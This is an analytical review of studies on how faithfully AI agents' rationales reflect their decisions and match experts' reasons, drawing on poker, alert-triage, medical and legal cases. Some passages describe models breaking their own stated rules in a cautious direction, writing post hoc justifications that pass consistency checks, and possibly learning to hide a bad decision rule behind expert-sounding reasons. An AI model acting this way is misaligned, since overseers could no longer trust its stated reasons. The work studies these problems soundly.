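Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, separates the check on the verdict from the check on the action. The setting is Texas Hold'em poker, where a player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise it. Two numbers guide the choice. Equity is roughly the player's chance of winning. Pot odds are the price of staying in:

pot odds = amount to call / (pot + amount to call).

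If the pot holds 50 chips and a player must add 10 to call, the pot odds are 10/60 = 0.167. Calling then gains chips on average if equity is above 0.167.

Wang had agents write four labelled lines before each action:

1. EQUITY: the agent's estimate, from 0 to 1.
2. POT_ODDS: the agent's figure for the pot odds.
3. RULE: fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.
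4. DECISION: fold, check, call or raise. (To check is to stay in without betting when there is no bet to match.)

The agent then gave its action in a format the poker program could execute. The reasoning-to-conclusion check tests whether line 4 follows from lines 1 to 3, and the conclusion-to-action check tests whether the action matches line 4.

In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The threshold for raising was 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217, so the rule required a raise. The agent instead wrote "call", explaining that its hand had only "marginal strength" against several opponents, and then called. This action matched its written decision, which broke the rule it had written one line earlier.

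To see how often this happened, Wang compared Haiku's decisions over 150 hands with a reference action that a similar rule calculated from simulated deals. Haiku differed from the reference in 731 of 1,928 usable decisions. All four lines were readable in 653 of those 731 decisions, so Wang could look for the source of the error. A second run used DeepSeek-Reasoner.

| Source of the error | Claude Haiku 4.5 (653 errors) | DeepSeek-Reasoner (466 errors) |
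|---|---|---|
| Equity estimate off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Decision breaks the stated rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Close to the threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |

Haiku broke the stated rule in 218 of its errors, and 99.5% of those were on the cautious side. On average, its equity was 0.19 above the threshold for raising, so these were not close calls. Wang argues that mistakes in comparing two numbers would have gone in both directions, and that hedging phrases were overriding the rule. To test this, Wang told some agents to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats. The share of decisions that broke the rule fell from 13.9% to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6% to 68.8%.

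The effect of that instruction is better evidence for Wang's account than the 99.5% figure, which partly reflects how often the rule required a raise. Any departure from a required raise is cautious, and the rule requires a raise very often when there is no bet to call, because the pot odds are then 0 and any equity above 0.05 is enough. Some of Haiku's departures may have been better poker than following the rule. The prompt also supplied the rule's wording, so Haiku was overriding a rule it had been told to copy, which is not quite the same as contradicting its own principle.

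Wang's results for the conclusion-to-action check depend on how the program reads the conclusion. One program searched the agent's prose for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match as the conclusion. It flagged contradictions between conclusion and action in 26.4% of cases for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When Wang used the explicit DECISION line instead, the rates were 0.7% and 1.8%. DeepSeek's rate was 1.4%, although only 62% of its responses contained a usable line.

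The phrase search failed because players discuss several options before choosing one. In "I should raise, though against a stronger player it would be best to call", the last match is "call". The search also found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses. An explicit tag avoids these problems, but the agent writes it just before the action and can copy it. A low mismatch rate therefore shows only that the agent carries out the decision it has just announced, not that the preceding reasons support that decision.

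### Inconsistency that the measurement creates

An experiment can also separate the action from the rationale by design. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, studied groups of agents that decide whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts. The agents, all copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B, produced an answer and a one-sentence reason. The researchers did not simply use that answer as the action. They read off the probability P that the model gave to "dismiss", adjusted it and drew the action at random:

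P_T = σ(logit(P) / T), with T = 0.7.

Here logit(P) = ln(P / (1 − P)), and σ is its inverse, which turns the result back into a probability. A T below 1 raises the probability of the more likely action.

Suppose P is 0.6 and the written reason argues for dismissal. P_T is then about 0.64, so about 36% of draws select "escalate" and contradict the reason. If P is 0.95, only about 1.5% do. Mismatches are therefore most common when the model is nearly undecided.

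In runs where agents could see each other's reasons, the action taken differed from the one the agent had argued for in 27.2% of 92,874 decisions. The experimenters' software drew the action after the model had answered, so these mismatches don't show that agents often act against their own reasons. The rate was only 3.3% in runs where the reasons stayed hidden, so it also depends on the conditions in which the agents work.

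Ordinary agent software can cause a similar problem. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined ten harnesses, the software that carries a model's tool calls to the programs that execute them, and found that all ten altered some calls. In a commercial product, analysis based only on the visible record of calls and results attributed 95.1% of failures to the model, although more than half arose between the model and the program. An auditor who finds that an agent announced one thing and did another should check both what the model sent and what the tool received.

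The consistency rate also depends on the judge. In *The Patent Lottery*, two judge models applied the same consistency criterion to the same 1,400 examination records. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 83.1% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 61.1%, a 22-point difference that comes entirely from the judges. A consistency rate is hard to interpret without knowing who or what produced the labels, how the verdict was extracted and whether the model being evaluated selected the action itself.

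### Rationales written to fit the verdict

Magistrali and Shani removed the mismatches before other agents could read them. When an agent's reason contradicted the randomly drawn action, they discarded it and either had the model write a new one for that action or left the reason blank. New reasons accounted for 11.0% of decisions and blanks for 16.2%, so about one in eight of the reasons that agents received had been written to justify the result of a random draw. Magistrali and Shani call these "post hoc justifications". Because they were written after the draw determined the action, they could pass a consistency check perfectly without explaining why the action was chosen.

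Models can write explanations that are almost perfectly consistent with decisions they did not make, as Lee and colleagues' training data show. The researchers took labels from human ratings of images and asked a model to write a rationale for each one. Between 98.1% and 100% of the sampled rationales passed the derivability test, but only 79.9% to 85.6% made claims that the image supported.

An agent that decides for itself can also pass all four checks without giving the real reason for its decision. The triage agent that escalates every alert about an account with payment rights, but cites only the two sign-ins, would pass if its reasoning text also discussed only the sign-ins.

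A failed consistency check is more informative than a pass, provided the measurement is sound. If an agent's reasons support closing an alert but it escalates, those reasons can't be a full account of the decision. A pass doesn't show whether the agent used its reasons to reach the verdict or came up with them afterward.

Training can also improve consistency without tying the verdict more closely to the evidence. When Lee and colleagues trained smaller models on rationales written for given labels, the models' consistency rose by about 9 percentage points on average. But when they edited the images to weaken the evidence a rationale cited, the models' confidence in their verdicts fell less often than before training.

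## Comparing the agent's reasons with those of experts

An agent can give coherent reasons that no specialist would give. To check for this, researchers compare the agent's reasons with an expert's rationale for the same case. They split both texts into atomic reasons, each a single claim that makes sense on its own. A person or a judge model then matches the agent's reasons with the expert's, and the researchers count the matches.

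They can turn the count into two different fractions:

share of the expert's reasons recovered = expert reasons the agent also gives / all the expert's reasons

share of the agent's reasons accepted = agent reasons the expert gives or accepts / all the agent's reasons

Agreement with an expert can be measured as the fraction of the expert's reasons that the agent also gives, or as the fraction of the agent's reasons that the expert also gives. The first is the completeness formula with the expert's reasons as the list. An agent that omits some of the expert's reasons scores lower on the first, while an agent that adds irrelevant reasons scores lower on the second. Papers may describe either fraction as alignment with experts, so a score is hard to interpret until the reader knows which one it is.

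### Counting the expert reasons an agent recovers

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured the recovered share. The paper comes from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models and studies language models that act as judges. Each model sees a user's request and two answers to it, lists its reasons, and says which answer human experts would prefer. The method, called MetaJudge, has five steps:

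1. Human experts had already compared the answers and explained their preferences. GPT-5 splits these explanations into atomic reasons, keeping specific criticisms and dropping general remarks such as "B is more helpful". The test set has 1,000 cases with three to seven human reasons each.
2. The model under test lists a fixed number of reasons, such as five, in order of importance, and then gives its verdict.
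3. A judge model compares human reason i with model reason j and gives the pair a score s_ij between 0 and 1. A full match needs the same point and the same key evidence. A vague statement of the problem gets 0.
4. The method pairs up the reasons so that each is used at most once and the total is as high as possible: S = max_π Σ s_ij, where π is a set of pairs.
5. The final score is the average share recovered over N cases: RC = (1/N) Σ S_k / H_k, where H_k is the number of human reasons in case k.

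The one-to-one rule in step 4 prevents a model from getting credit more than once for one broad reason. If a model writes "A omits the product name and exceeds the length limit" as a single reason, that reason can match only one of the two human reasons on those points.

RC stands for "Rationale Consistency", but the score measures how closely the model's reasons match those of experts. It doesn't test whether the model's reasons contradict one another or the verdict. Wang and colleagues also use "deceptive alignment" unusually, to mean a judge that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the phrase normally describes a model that behaves as its trainers want while pursuing a different goal.

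In the paper's main example, a user asks for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters and the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress. The human experts prefer answer B and give four reasons: A omits the product name, A uses hashtags, A exceeds 100 characters, and B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also choose B. o3 gives three of the experts' four reasons and scores 75%, while o3-mini gives none and scores 0%. o3-mini praises B's emojis and its heading, "Under 100 Characters", without checking how long the advertisements are.

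This example is extreme, but the difference between the two models held across the test set. o3-mini chose the right answer about as often as o3, but its alignment score was almost 50% lower. The best alignment score among the 19 models tested was only about 0.4.

The score is the share of the human reasons that a model matches, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of the model's reasons were bad. Reasons that match nothing on the human list don't affect the score, so a model gets no credit for finding a real fault that the annotators missed. The limit on the number of reasons can also cap the score. A model that may give five can score at most 5/7, or 0.71, on a case with seven human reasons.

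The phrase "for the wrong reasons" is also accurate only if the model used the reasons it listed. o3-mini might have preferred B because of the missing product name but not listed that reason. A low score shows that the model's stated reasons differ from the experts', which is a problem for anyone who has to rely on them, but it doesn't show how the model decided.

### Training a model to give expert reasons

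Wang and colleagues also used the comparison to train models. The reward is the product of a score for the verdict and a score for the reasons:

R = R_outcome × R_rationale

R_outcome is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. R_rationale is average precision, which rewards a model for putting matching reasons near the top of its list:

R_rationale = (1/H) Σ P@k · I(k)

Here I(k) is 1 if the model's kth reason matches a human one and 0 otherwise, and P@k is the share of its first k reasons that match. Suppose there are four human reasons and the model matches two of them. It scores (1 + 2/3)/4 ≈ 0.42 if the matches are its first and third reasons, but only (1/4 + 2/5)/4 ≈ 0.16 if they are its fourth and fifth.

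The table gives the alignment scores before and after training. The creative-writing cases came from a different group of annotators.

| Training | Main test set | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 0.372 | 0.253 |

Rewarding only the verdict made the reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Adding the reward for reasons almost eliminated such praise and raised alignment on the main test set from 25% to 37%.

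The gain on creative writing was much smaller, at 1.4 percentage points. The training reasons came from the same collection as the main test set, so the model may partly have learned what those annotators tend to mention. The gain in a new field would probably be less than 12 points.

### Checking each claim against expert criteria

MetaJudge needs a human rationale for every case, which is expensive. Havaldar, You and colleagues (*T-FIX*, 2025, revised 2026) instead ask experts for one list of criteria per task, which they can then use to score any number of explanations without going back to the experts. One criterion for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is that patients over 65 are at greater risk of rapid deterioration.

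An OpenAI research tool drafted the lists of criteria from published literature, and ten specialists in medicine, cosmology and psychology corrected them. The specialists left about 90% of the criteria unchanged. This may mean they agreed with them, but people who edit a draft can also overlook what it leaves out.

The scoring has four stages, with a judge model doing the work at each:

1. **Extraction.** Split the explanation into n atomic claims and merge repetitions, so that saying the same thing twice earns nothing extra.
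2. **Filtering.** Give 0 to claims that the case data don't support or that don't help explain the verdict. About 77% of claims pass.
3. **Grouping.** For each criterion, collect the claims that bear on it and score the group 1 for complete alignment, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none.
4. **Averaging.** Give each claim the highest score of any group it belongs to, then average over all n claims, including those filtered out.

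If a_i is the score that claim i ends up with, then

T-FIX score = (1/n) Σ a_i.

The third stage uses groups of claims because some expert criteria require several facts. A fever alone is weak evidence of sepsis, but together with other abnormal vital signs it can meet a standard definition of an inflammatory response. The fourth stage gives each claim the highest score among its groups, so that a claim isn't penalised for a loose connection to a second criterion. For example, if a fast heart rate belongs to one group that scored 1 and another that scored 0.5, it gets 1 rather than the average of 0.75.

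Havaldar and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 100 cases for each of seven tasks. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The ranges below are for a basic prompt that asks for an answer and an explanation.

| Task | T-FIX score | Task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate properties of the universe from maps of matter | 0.74–0.90 | Mean squared error 0.035–0.097 |
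| Classify supernovae and similar objects from changes in brightness | 0.63–0.89 | 4–24% correct |
| Rate the politeness of a message from 1 to 5 | 0.83–0.89 | Mean squared error 0.68–1.05 |
| Identify the emotion in a Reddit comment | 0.87–0.92 | 27–41% correct |
| Find safe and unsafe areas in gallbladder surgery images | 0.54–0.76 | Overlap with the correct areas 0.01–0.29 (maximum 1) |
| Predict cardiac arrest from heart recordings | 0.32–0.68 | 39–68% correct |
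| Predict sepsis from health records | 0.36–0.56 | 59–65% correct |

Across all prompts, scores were mostly between 0.63 and 0.91 in cosmology and psychology, and much lower on cardiac arrest and sepsis. Asking the models to reason step by step, question themselves or divide the task into smaller questions didn't consistently help.

Some of the difference comes from how demanding the criteria are. An explanation may meet a politeness criterion just by noting that the speaker said "thank you". In the sepsis task, a claim that advanced age is a risk factor counts as only partial because it doesn't give the threshold of 65. A clinician might consider that a small omission, so a score of 0.5 on sepsis doesn't necessarily mean that half the reasoning was medically wrong.

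### Two scores for the same alert

In the invented alert case, the expert gives four reasons (the sign-ins, the second-factor reset, the forwarding rule and the payment rights) and the agent gives three (the sign-ins, "suspicious mailbox activity" and the time).

Suppose the security team applies T-FIX with the expert's four reasons as its criteria. The sign-ins fully match one criterion and score 1. The mailbox remark relates to the forwarding rule but lacks detail, so it scores 0.5. The time matches no criterion and scores 0. The average score is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5.

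MetaJudge gives the agent credit for one of the expert's four reasons, the sign-ins. The agent doesn't mention the reset or the payment rights, and its remark about the mailbox is too vague to count, so the score is 1/4 = 0.25. A more lenient judge model might give the mailbox remark 0.25 as a slight match, which would raise the score to 1.25/4, or 0.31.

The scores diverge further if the agent changes what it writes:

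| Rationale | T-FIX | MetaJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-ins, vague mailbox remark, time | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Sign-ins only | 1 | 0.25 |
| All four expert reasons | 1 | 1 |
| All four expert reasons and the registered laptop | 0.8 | 1 |

An agent that makes only its best claim gets a perfect T-FIX score, since the formula divides by the number of claims the agent makes. Leaving out three of the expert's reasons doesn't lower its score. MetaJudge detects the omissions, but it doesn't deduct for irrelevant reasons in a longer list.

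In the last row, the agent also mentions the laptop, which is evidence against an attack. Under T-FIX, this is a fifth claim, and because it doesn't support the verdict, it lowers the score to 4/5. A team that used this score to choose between agents would favour those that omit contrary evidence, unless it added a criterion that rewards mentioning it.

The T-FIX score also depends on the choice of criteria. If the team adds a criterion for unusual hours, which the expert might accept as a reason, the original rationale's score rises to 2.5/3, or 0.83, although the rationale hasn't changed. Experts can disagree about such additions, and their disagreement affects the score.

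### Medical reasoning, one expert step at a time

*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, LLM-w-Rationale, for comparing a model's rationale with an expert's reasoning. Ten medical experts wrote step-by-step solutions to 500 difficult questions. A judge model marks each expert step as supported or not by the rationale as a whole, and the score is the share of steps marked as supported.

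Like MetaJudge, this measures the share of expert steps recovered, but it has no one-to-one rule, so one sentence in the rationale can support several expert steps. This is useful in medicine, where a model may combine in one sentence what the expert wrote as three steps. It also gives a broad statement more chances to earn credit than MetaJudge would.

To test the method, medical experts read rationales from 12 models and counted how many of the necessary steps each contained. Their scores correlated with those from LLM-w-Rationale at 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the model. When the judge had to work out the necessary steps itself, the correlations were only 0.01 to 0.27. That judge's scores were also far too high, averaging between 0.82 and 0.91 for each model, while the experts' averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.76.

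The expert steps therefore made most of the difference, but they also take the most work to produce. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, scoring the whole set took about 52 minutes, compared with about 62 hours for the human experts. This comparison leaves out the time spent writing the 500 reference solutions.

Searching the whole rationale can also produce errors. In one case, the judge counted a line of reasoning as support for an expert step even though the model later rejected it. The same could happen with an agent's reasoning text, which often includes possibilities that the agent later rules out. A team that wants to know which reasons the agent ultimately accepts would do better to score its final explanation.

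### Why similar wording is a poor substitute

It would be much cheaper to compute how similar the two texts are. Older measures count shared words. Newer ones use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and compare two texts X and Y by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

cos θ = (X · Y) / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Zhou and colleagues tried five text-similarity measures on the medical rationales, and the measures' correlations with the experts' scores ranged from −0.17 to 0.45.

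A small study of essay marking suggests why. In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) had seven models mark 30 emails by American students of Chinese on a scale from 0 to 6, and compared each model's rationale with one human rater's. If similarity between rationales reflected agreement, it should have been highest when the model and the rater gave the same mark.

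| Model | Same mark | One point apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.460 | 0.544 |
| GPT-4 | 0.433 | 0.479 |
| GPT-4o | 0.452 | 0.457 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.446 | 0.421 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.451 | 0.581 (one essay) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.574 | 0.622 |
| o1 | 0.597 | 0.610 |

Average similarity was higher when marks differed by one point than when they matched, for every model except Gemini 1.5. Hua and colleagues write in their discussion that similarity was consistently higher when marks matched, but their figures contradict this. Most of the averages are based on only 10 to 19 essays, and the models are old, so the data don't establish that similarity rises when markers disagree. They are still a reason not to use similarity as a measure of agreement.

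Two rationales about the same email will refer to the same content and marking scheme, whatever their conclusions. For example, "The ideas are well connected" and "the ideas are not well connected" differ only by the word "not". The researchers used a standard list to remove common words, including "not", before the comparison, so these two sentences would have become identical.

### Comparing kinds of reasons

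In open-ended decisions, two people can choose the same action for similar reasons that don't match point by point. Researchers can compare such reasons by labeling both sets with a shared list of themes. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support conversations, does this for human and model judges who choose the better of two replies. Its themes include "names the feeling" and "offers a doable next step". The analysis also adjusts for the length and position of the replies, so that a shared preference for long replies isn't mistaken for shared reasoning.

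This comparison needs reasons from both the agent and the experts. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of six models with those of human players in four crisis simulations, including one about Taiwan and one about the Arctic. The human players were groups of students in business and policy programmes at American universities. The paper refers at one point to "expert judgment", but the students made the choices, from a menu of actions written by experts.

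The models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of decisions in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. The models also explained their choices, and GPT-4o labelled each explanation by its main argument. For every model, the most common argument was maintaining stability and avoiding escalation (34% to 38% of explanations), followed by economic interests (17% to 21%). The models rarely argued in openly adversarial terms.

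Solopova and colleagues did not analyse the students' reasons in this way, so their results can't show whether the models argued differently from the students. The students, too, might have talked mostly about stability, and where a model and a group of students chose the same action, their reasons might have differed. To find out, the researchers would have to collect written reasons from the students and label them with the same list.

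### Do better reasons go with better verdicts?

Studies appear to disagree on whether expert alignment goes with accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that models with higher alignment generally chose the right answer more often, with exceptions such as o3-mini. Havaldar and colleagues found no consistent link and call alignment "orthogonal" to, or independent of, accuracy.

One difference is that MetaJudge compares 19 models, with one data point for each, while T-FIX compares a model's explanations on the cases it gets right with those on the cases it gets wrong. Both results can be true. Suppose model A gets 60% of cases right and has an average alignment of 0.2 on right and wrong answers alike, while model B gets 80% right and has an average of 0.4 on both. Model B is more accurate and its explanations are better aligned, but within each model, alignment doesn't help a reader tell right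 answers from wrong ones.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the models tested in T-FIX don't show a consistent relationship between alignment and accuracy either. On supernovae, the two OpenAI models had the best-aligned explanations with the basic prompt and were among the three most accurate. On sepsis, the two Gemini models had the best-aligned explanations and were the least accurate, although the models' accuracies were too close for the order to mean much.

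The tasks also differ. In MetaJudge, the reasons are specific faults in two answers, and a model that has found the serious fault in one of them has nearly reached the verdict. T-FIX criteria are general principles, which can support a wrong answer as well as a right one. A model can correctly say that an object brightened quickly and then faded, which astronomers consider relevant, and still name the wrong type of supernova. On the supernova task, the models' explanations scored 0.63 to 0.89 with the basic prompt, while at most 24% of their answers were right.

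"Orthogonal" is probably too strong, because the T-FIX study could easily have missed a weak correlation. With 100 cases per task, it had an 86% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, but only a 52% chance for 0.2 and 17% for 0.1. In the medical study, Zhou and colleagues found a moderate average correlation of 0.46 between accuracy and their reasoning score. Even there, the model with the highest reasoning score, MedGemma-27B (0.77), answered only 38% of the questions correctly, while the most accurate model, o3, answered 69% correctly with a lower reasoning score.

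Training experiments give more direct evidence that agreeing with experts' reasons is connected to reaching the right verdict. When Wang and colleagues rewarded reasons as well as verdicts, the larger of their two models averaged 84.6% on two other benchmarks, compared with 80.3% after training on verdicts alone. The smaller model averaged 82.9%, compared with 76.8%. Learning to look for the faults that experts mention seems to help a model judge. But a security team with a single agent needs to compare that agent's verdicts across cases, and the evidence for a connection there is weak. The team shouldn't assume that a verdict is more likely to be right because its rationale sounds like an expert's.

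### Learning how experts write

Because a model trains on large amounts of professional writing, it can learn which reasons experts give in a type of case without learning to decide as they do. Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that asking a model for an explanation can change its decision. An agent that lists expert reasons during a test may therefore decide differently in ordinary use, when nobody asks for its reasons.

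In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a study of industrial maintenance, models recommend what to do when a monitoring rule detects a fault. Specialists rated 27 of one model's rationales, mostly favourably. But when the researchers inverted the logic of the rules, models did not detect the change. A specialist reasoning from the rule would be expected to see it. The sample of rationales is small, but the result suggests that the models could write rationales that experts accept without following the logic the experts would use.

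In the MetaJudge experiments, Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for its reasons alone, and it began to give verdicts that contradicted those reasons. It had learned to produce the reasons on the human list, but the reward did not require it to use them in reaching its verdicts.

Rewarding the verdict as well removes the agent's incentive to contradict itself, but doesn't require the agent to base its verdict on the reasons it gives. A triage agent that escalates any alert with "suspicious" in its title scores 0 on both T-FIX and MetaJudge if it gives that rule as its reason, and 1 on both if it lists the expert's four reasons instead. Training an agent for expert alignment could therefore teach it to stop disclosing a bad rule that it still uses.

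## How reliable the yardsticks are: human experts and judge models

Comparing an agent's rationale with an expert's assumes that the expert gives good reasons. Using a judge model for the comparison also assumes that the model can tell a good rationale from a bad one. Researchers have tested both assumptions and found problems with each.

### How well security analysts explain their decisions

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts at a security operations centre (SOC) six cases built from real alarms from that centre. The analysts had 30 minutes and their usual tools. For each case, they decided whether the alarm indicated a real security problem and wrote down why. Of the 72 responses, 60 (83%) had the right verdict, but only 22 (31%) had both the right verdict and a correct explanation.

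| Case | Right verdicts (of 12) | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan for weaknesses in the network | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' traffic that a firewall rule allows | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked connection to an attacker's server | 9 | 5 |
| Routine Windows connection check | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated transmissions on unstable WiFi | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script in quarantine | 10 | 4 |

(The last column adds up to 23, one more than the paper's total.)

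The gap between 83% and 31% exists partly because guessing would get about half the verdicts right, whereas an explanation had to identify what had set off the alarm. Some analysts only repeated the alert's name, much as the agent in the invented case took "suspicious mailbox activity" from a title. Moosmann and colleagues conclude that the analysts relied on intuition, but allow that some may have known the reason and expressed it badly. Most analysts said they had too little time.

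The participants were full-time analysts at one centre in German-speaking Europe. More than 70% had worked in IT for at least ten years, but none had been a SOC analyst for more than three years, and four had been one for less than six months. Seven described their own knowledge as basic. They were ordinary practitioners, and leading specialists might explain themselves better. Moosmann and colleagues saw no link between experience and good explanations. One person with over ten years in IT gave some of the weakest explanations, while another with a low opinion of their own ability gave several good ones. This evidence is anecdotal, and a statistical test on 12 people could have detected only a strong link.

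Grading the explanations also required judgement, and the three graders initially agreed on 82% of their labels. The only explanation that passed in the developer case was "developer test". One grader rejected it as vague, but another, who knew the centre's systems, accepted it. The paper also contradicts itself about the Windows case. It counts the alarm as false in the results, but a footnote calls it a true alarm because the machine should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, nine of the 60 verdicts counted as correct were wrong.

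### What people report about their own decisions

Psychologists have long known that people can give sincere but mistaken reasons for their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain a choice by looking for a plausible cause, as an outside observer would, and that the explanation is correct when that cause happens to be the real one.

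Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to explain choices they had not made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, 120 participants looked at pairs of photographs and chose the more attractive face. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most 26% of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained the choice, sometimes by mentioning a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. That feature can't have been the reason for the original choice. The researchers called this choice blindness and found little difference between these explanations and those for real choices.

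Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied to the sceptics in *Verbal Reports as Data*, arguing that a report's value depends on what the researcher asks for and when. People can usually report what they are thinking about during a task or soon afterwards. They are less reliable when they have to explain their behaviour, because they may have to infer causes they never paid attention to. The shoppers, for instance, had not been thinking about position, so they could not report it.

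The SOC study asked analysts to justify their decisions, so by this standard it reveals more about how they justify decisions than about how they make them. Having them think aloud would have come closer to Ericsson and Simon's conditions. Moosmann and colleagues mention an earlier study in which four analysts thought aloud while judging ten alerts each and got 36 of 40 verdicts right. They took a median of ten minutes per alert, about twice the time available in the newer study, and thinking aloud may have slowed them down.

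### Expert reasons as a standard

An expert's written reasons are therefore a standard for justifying a decision, but they may not record how the expert made it. In the invented alert case, the expert may have escalated because the alert resembled last month's incident, then listed four facts that a colleague would expect to see. An agent that cites the same four facts has given good reasons by the profession's standards, but the match doesn't show that the agent decided the way the expert did.

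Experts may also reject the features that a model did use. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) studied a model that reads the facts of a case and predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation. Because the model doesn't write reasons, the researchers used two methods, ISR and MaRC, to pick out fragments of the case that influenced its prediction. A legal expert read only these fragments for ten cases and judged whether they supported a finding of violation and whether they were sufficient for one. ISR's fragments failed both tests in nine cases, and MaRC's failed both in seven.

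MaRC had nevertheless done best on two measures of faithfulness. One measures how much of the model's confidence remains when it is given only the fragments, and the other how far its confidence falls without them. The result fits the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the expert may have rejected fragments for being unreadable even where the model had relied on legally relevant facts. Many fragments lacked a verb or broke off mid-sentence.

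Only one expert made these final judgements, so they don't measure how much lawyers differ. Some evidence comes from the training stage, when several experts judged whether individual fragments supported the outcome. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR. The team had already worked through pilot cases together to settle the guidelines.

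Havaldar and colleagues have one reply to such disagreement, which is that anyone who rejects the expert criteria in T-FIX can replace them. This makes the standard explicit, but someone still has to choose it, and the choice can determine which system looks better. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAuditor*, had people label 1,476 records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, then relabel the ambiguous ones under a strict standard and a lenient one. Without the paper's own improvements, two judge models had these accuracies:

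| Judge model | Strict labels | Lenient labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.5% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.2% | 90.0% |

A team would choose Claude under the strict standard and GPT-4.1 under the lenient one, although the agents' recorded behaviour is the same in both cases.

### What readers prefer

Instead of writing a standard, researchers can ask people which of two rationales they prefer. Li and colleagues studied which attributes people favor when they make this choice. They scored rationales on 12 attributes and trained a statistical model to predict from the scores which response people had chosen. The data came from two collections of human preferences, Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, and consisted mainly of mathematics and reasoning questions. Three judge models and the researchers each scored the attributes, which produced eight rankings of the attributes, one for each scorer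 on each collection.

Correctness was among the five most influential attributes in all eight rankings, completeness in seven, plausibility in five and faithfulness in only one. This is unsurprising because readers can check an answer or notice a missing step but can't see how the model reached its answer. Li and colleagues define plausibility as sounding right "regardless of truth", so people may favor a quality that makes false explanations easier to believe.

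Some of the rankings are hard to interpret. Informativeness counted in a rationale's favour in some and against it in others, depending partly on who did the scoring. The three human scorers were co-authors, and the rationales came from models as old as GPT-3.5. These limitations make the exact order less credible than the broad pattern.

Security staff may be similarly open to persuasion. *Too Much to Trust?*, a 2025 study, surveyed 248 security professionals and interviewed 24 analysts. Participants were willing to accept less accurate AI outputs if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence.

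Human ratings of a judge's reasoning have the same limitation. AgentAuditor, Luo and colleagues' system, shows a judge model similar past cases with worked reasoning before it assesses a new one. Human evaluators rated the models' explanations higher for logical structure, completeness and soundness than those the same models wrote without AgentAuditor. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's accuracy on R-Judge, a collection of agent records, also rose from 81.2% to 96.1%, close to the 95.7% average of individual human annotators.

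The researchers gave the model the correct label for those past cases and asked it to explain, so the worked reasoning was written to fit a known verdict. It still helped the judge, whose accuracy was only 83.3% with the past cases but no worked reasoning. Asking the judge to reason step by step without any past cases reduced accuracy to 77.8%, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the model overanalysing unlikely risks.

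### How far judge models agree with an expert

Raw agreement between a judge model and an expert can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose an expert rejects 80% of rationales. A judge that rejects everything agrees with the expert 80% of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each party uses each label. In the example, both are 0.8, so κ is 0.

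Namazov and colleagues asked three judge models to repeat the legal expert's assessments of 30 documents. Each of the ten cases had three documents, which contained the fragments from ISR, the fragments from MaRC, and the passages chosen by another lawyer. Kappa ranged from −0.23 to 0.40, where a negative value means that the judge agreed with the expert less often than chance would predict. The highest kappa, 0.40, was for Llama 3.1 70B on whether the passages were sufficient. Its 95% confidence interval was 0.05 to 0.71, so the true agreement could be anywhere from almost none to good.

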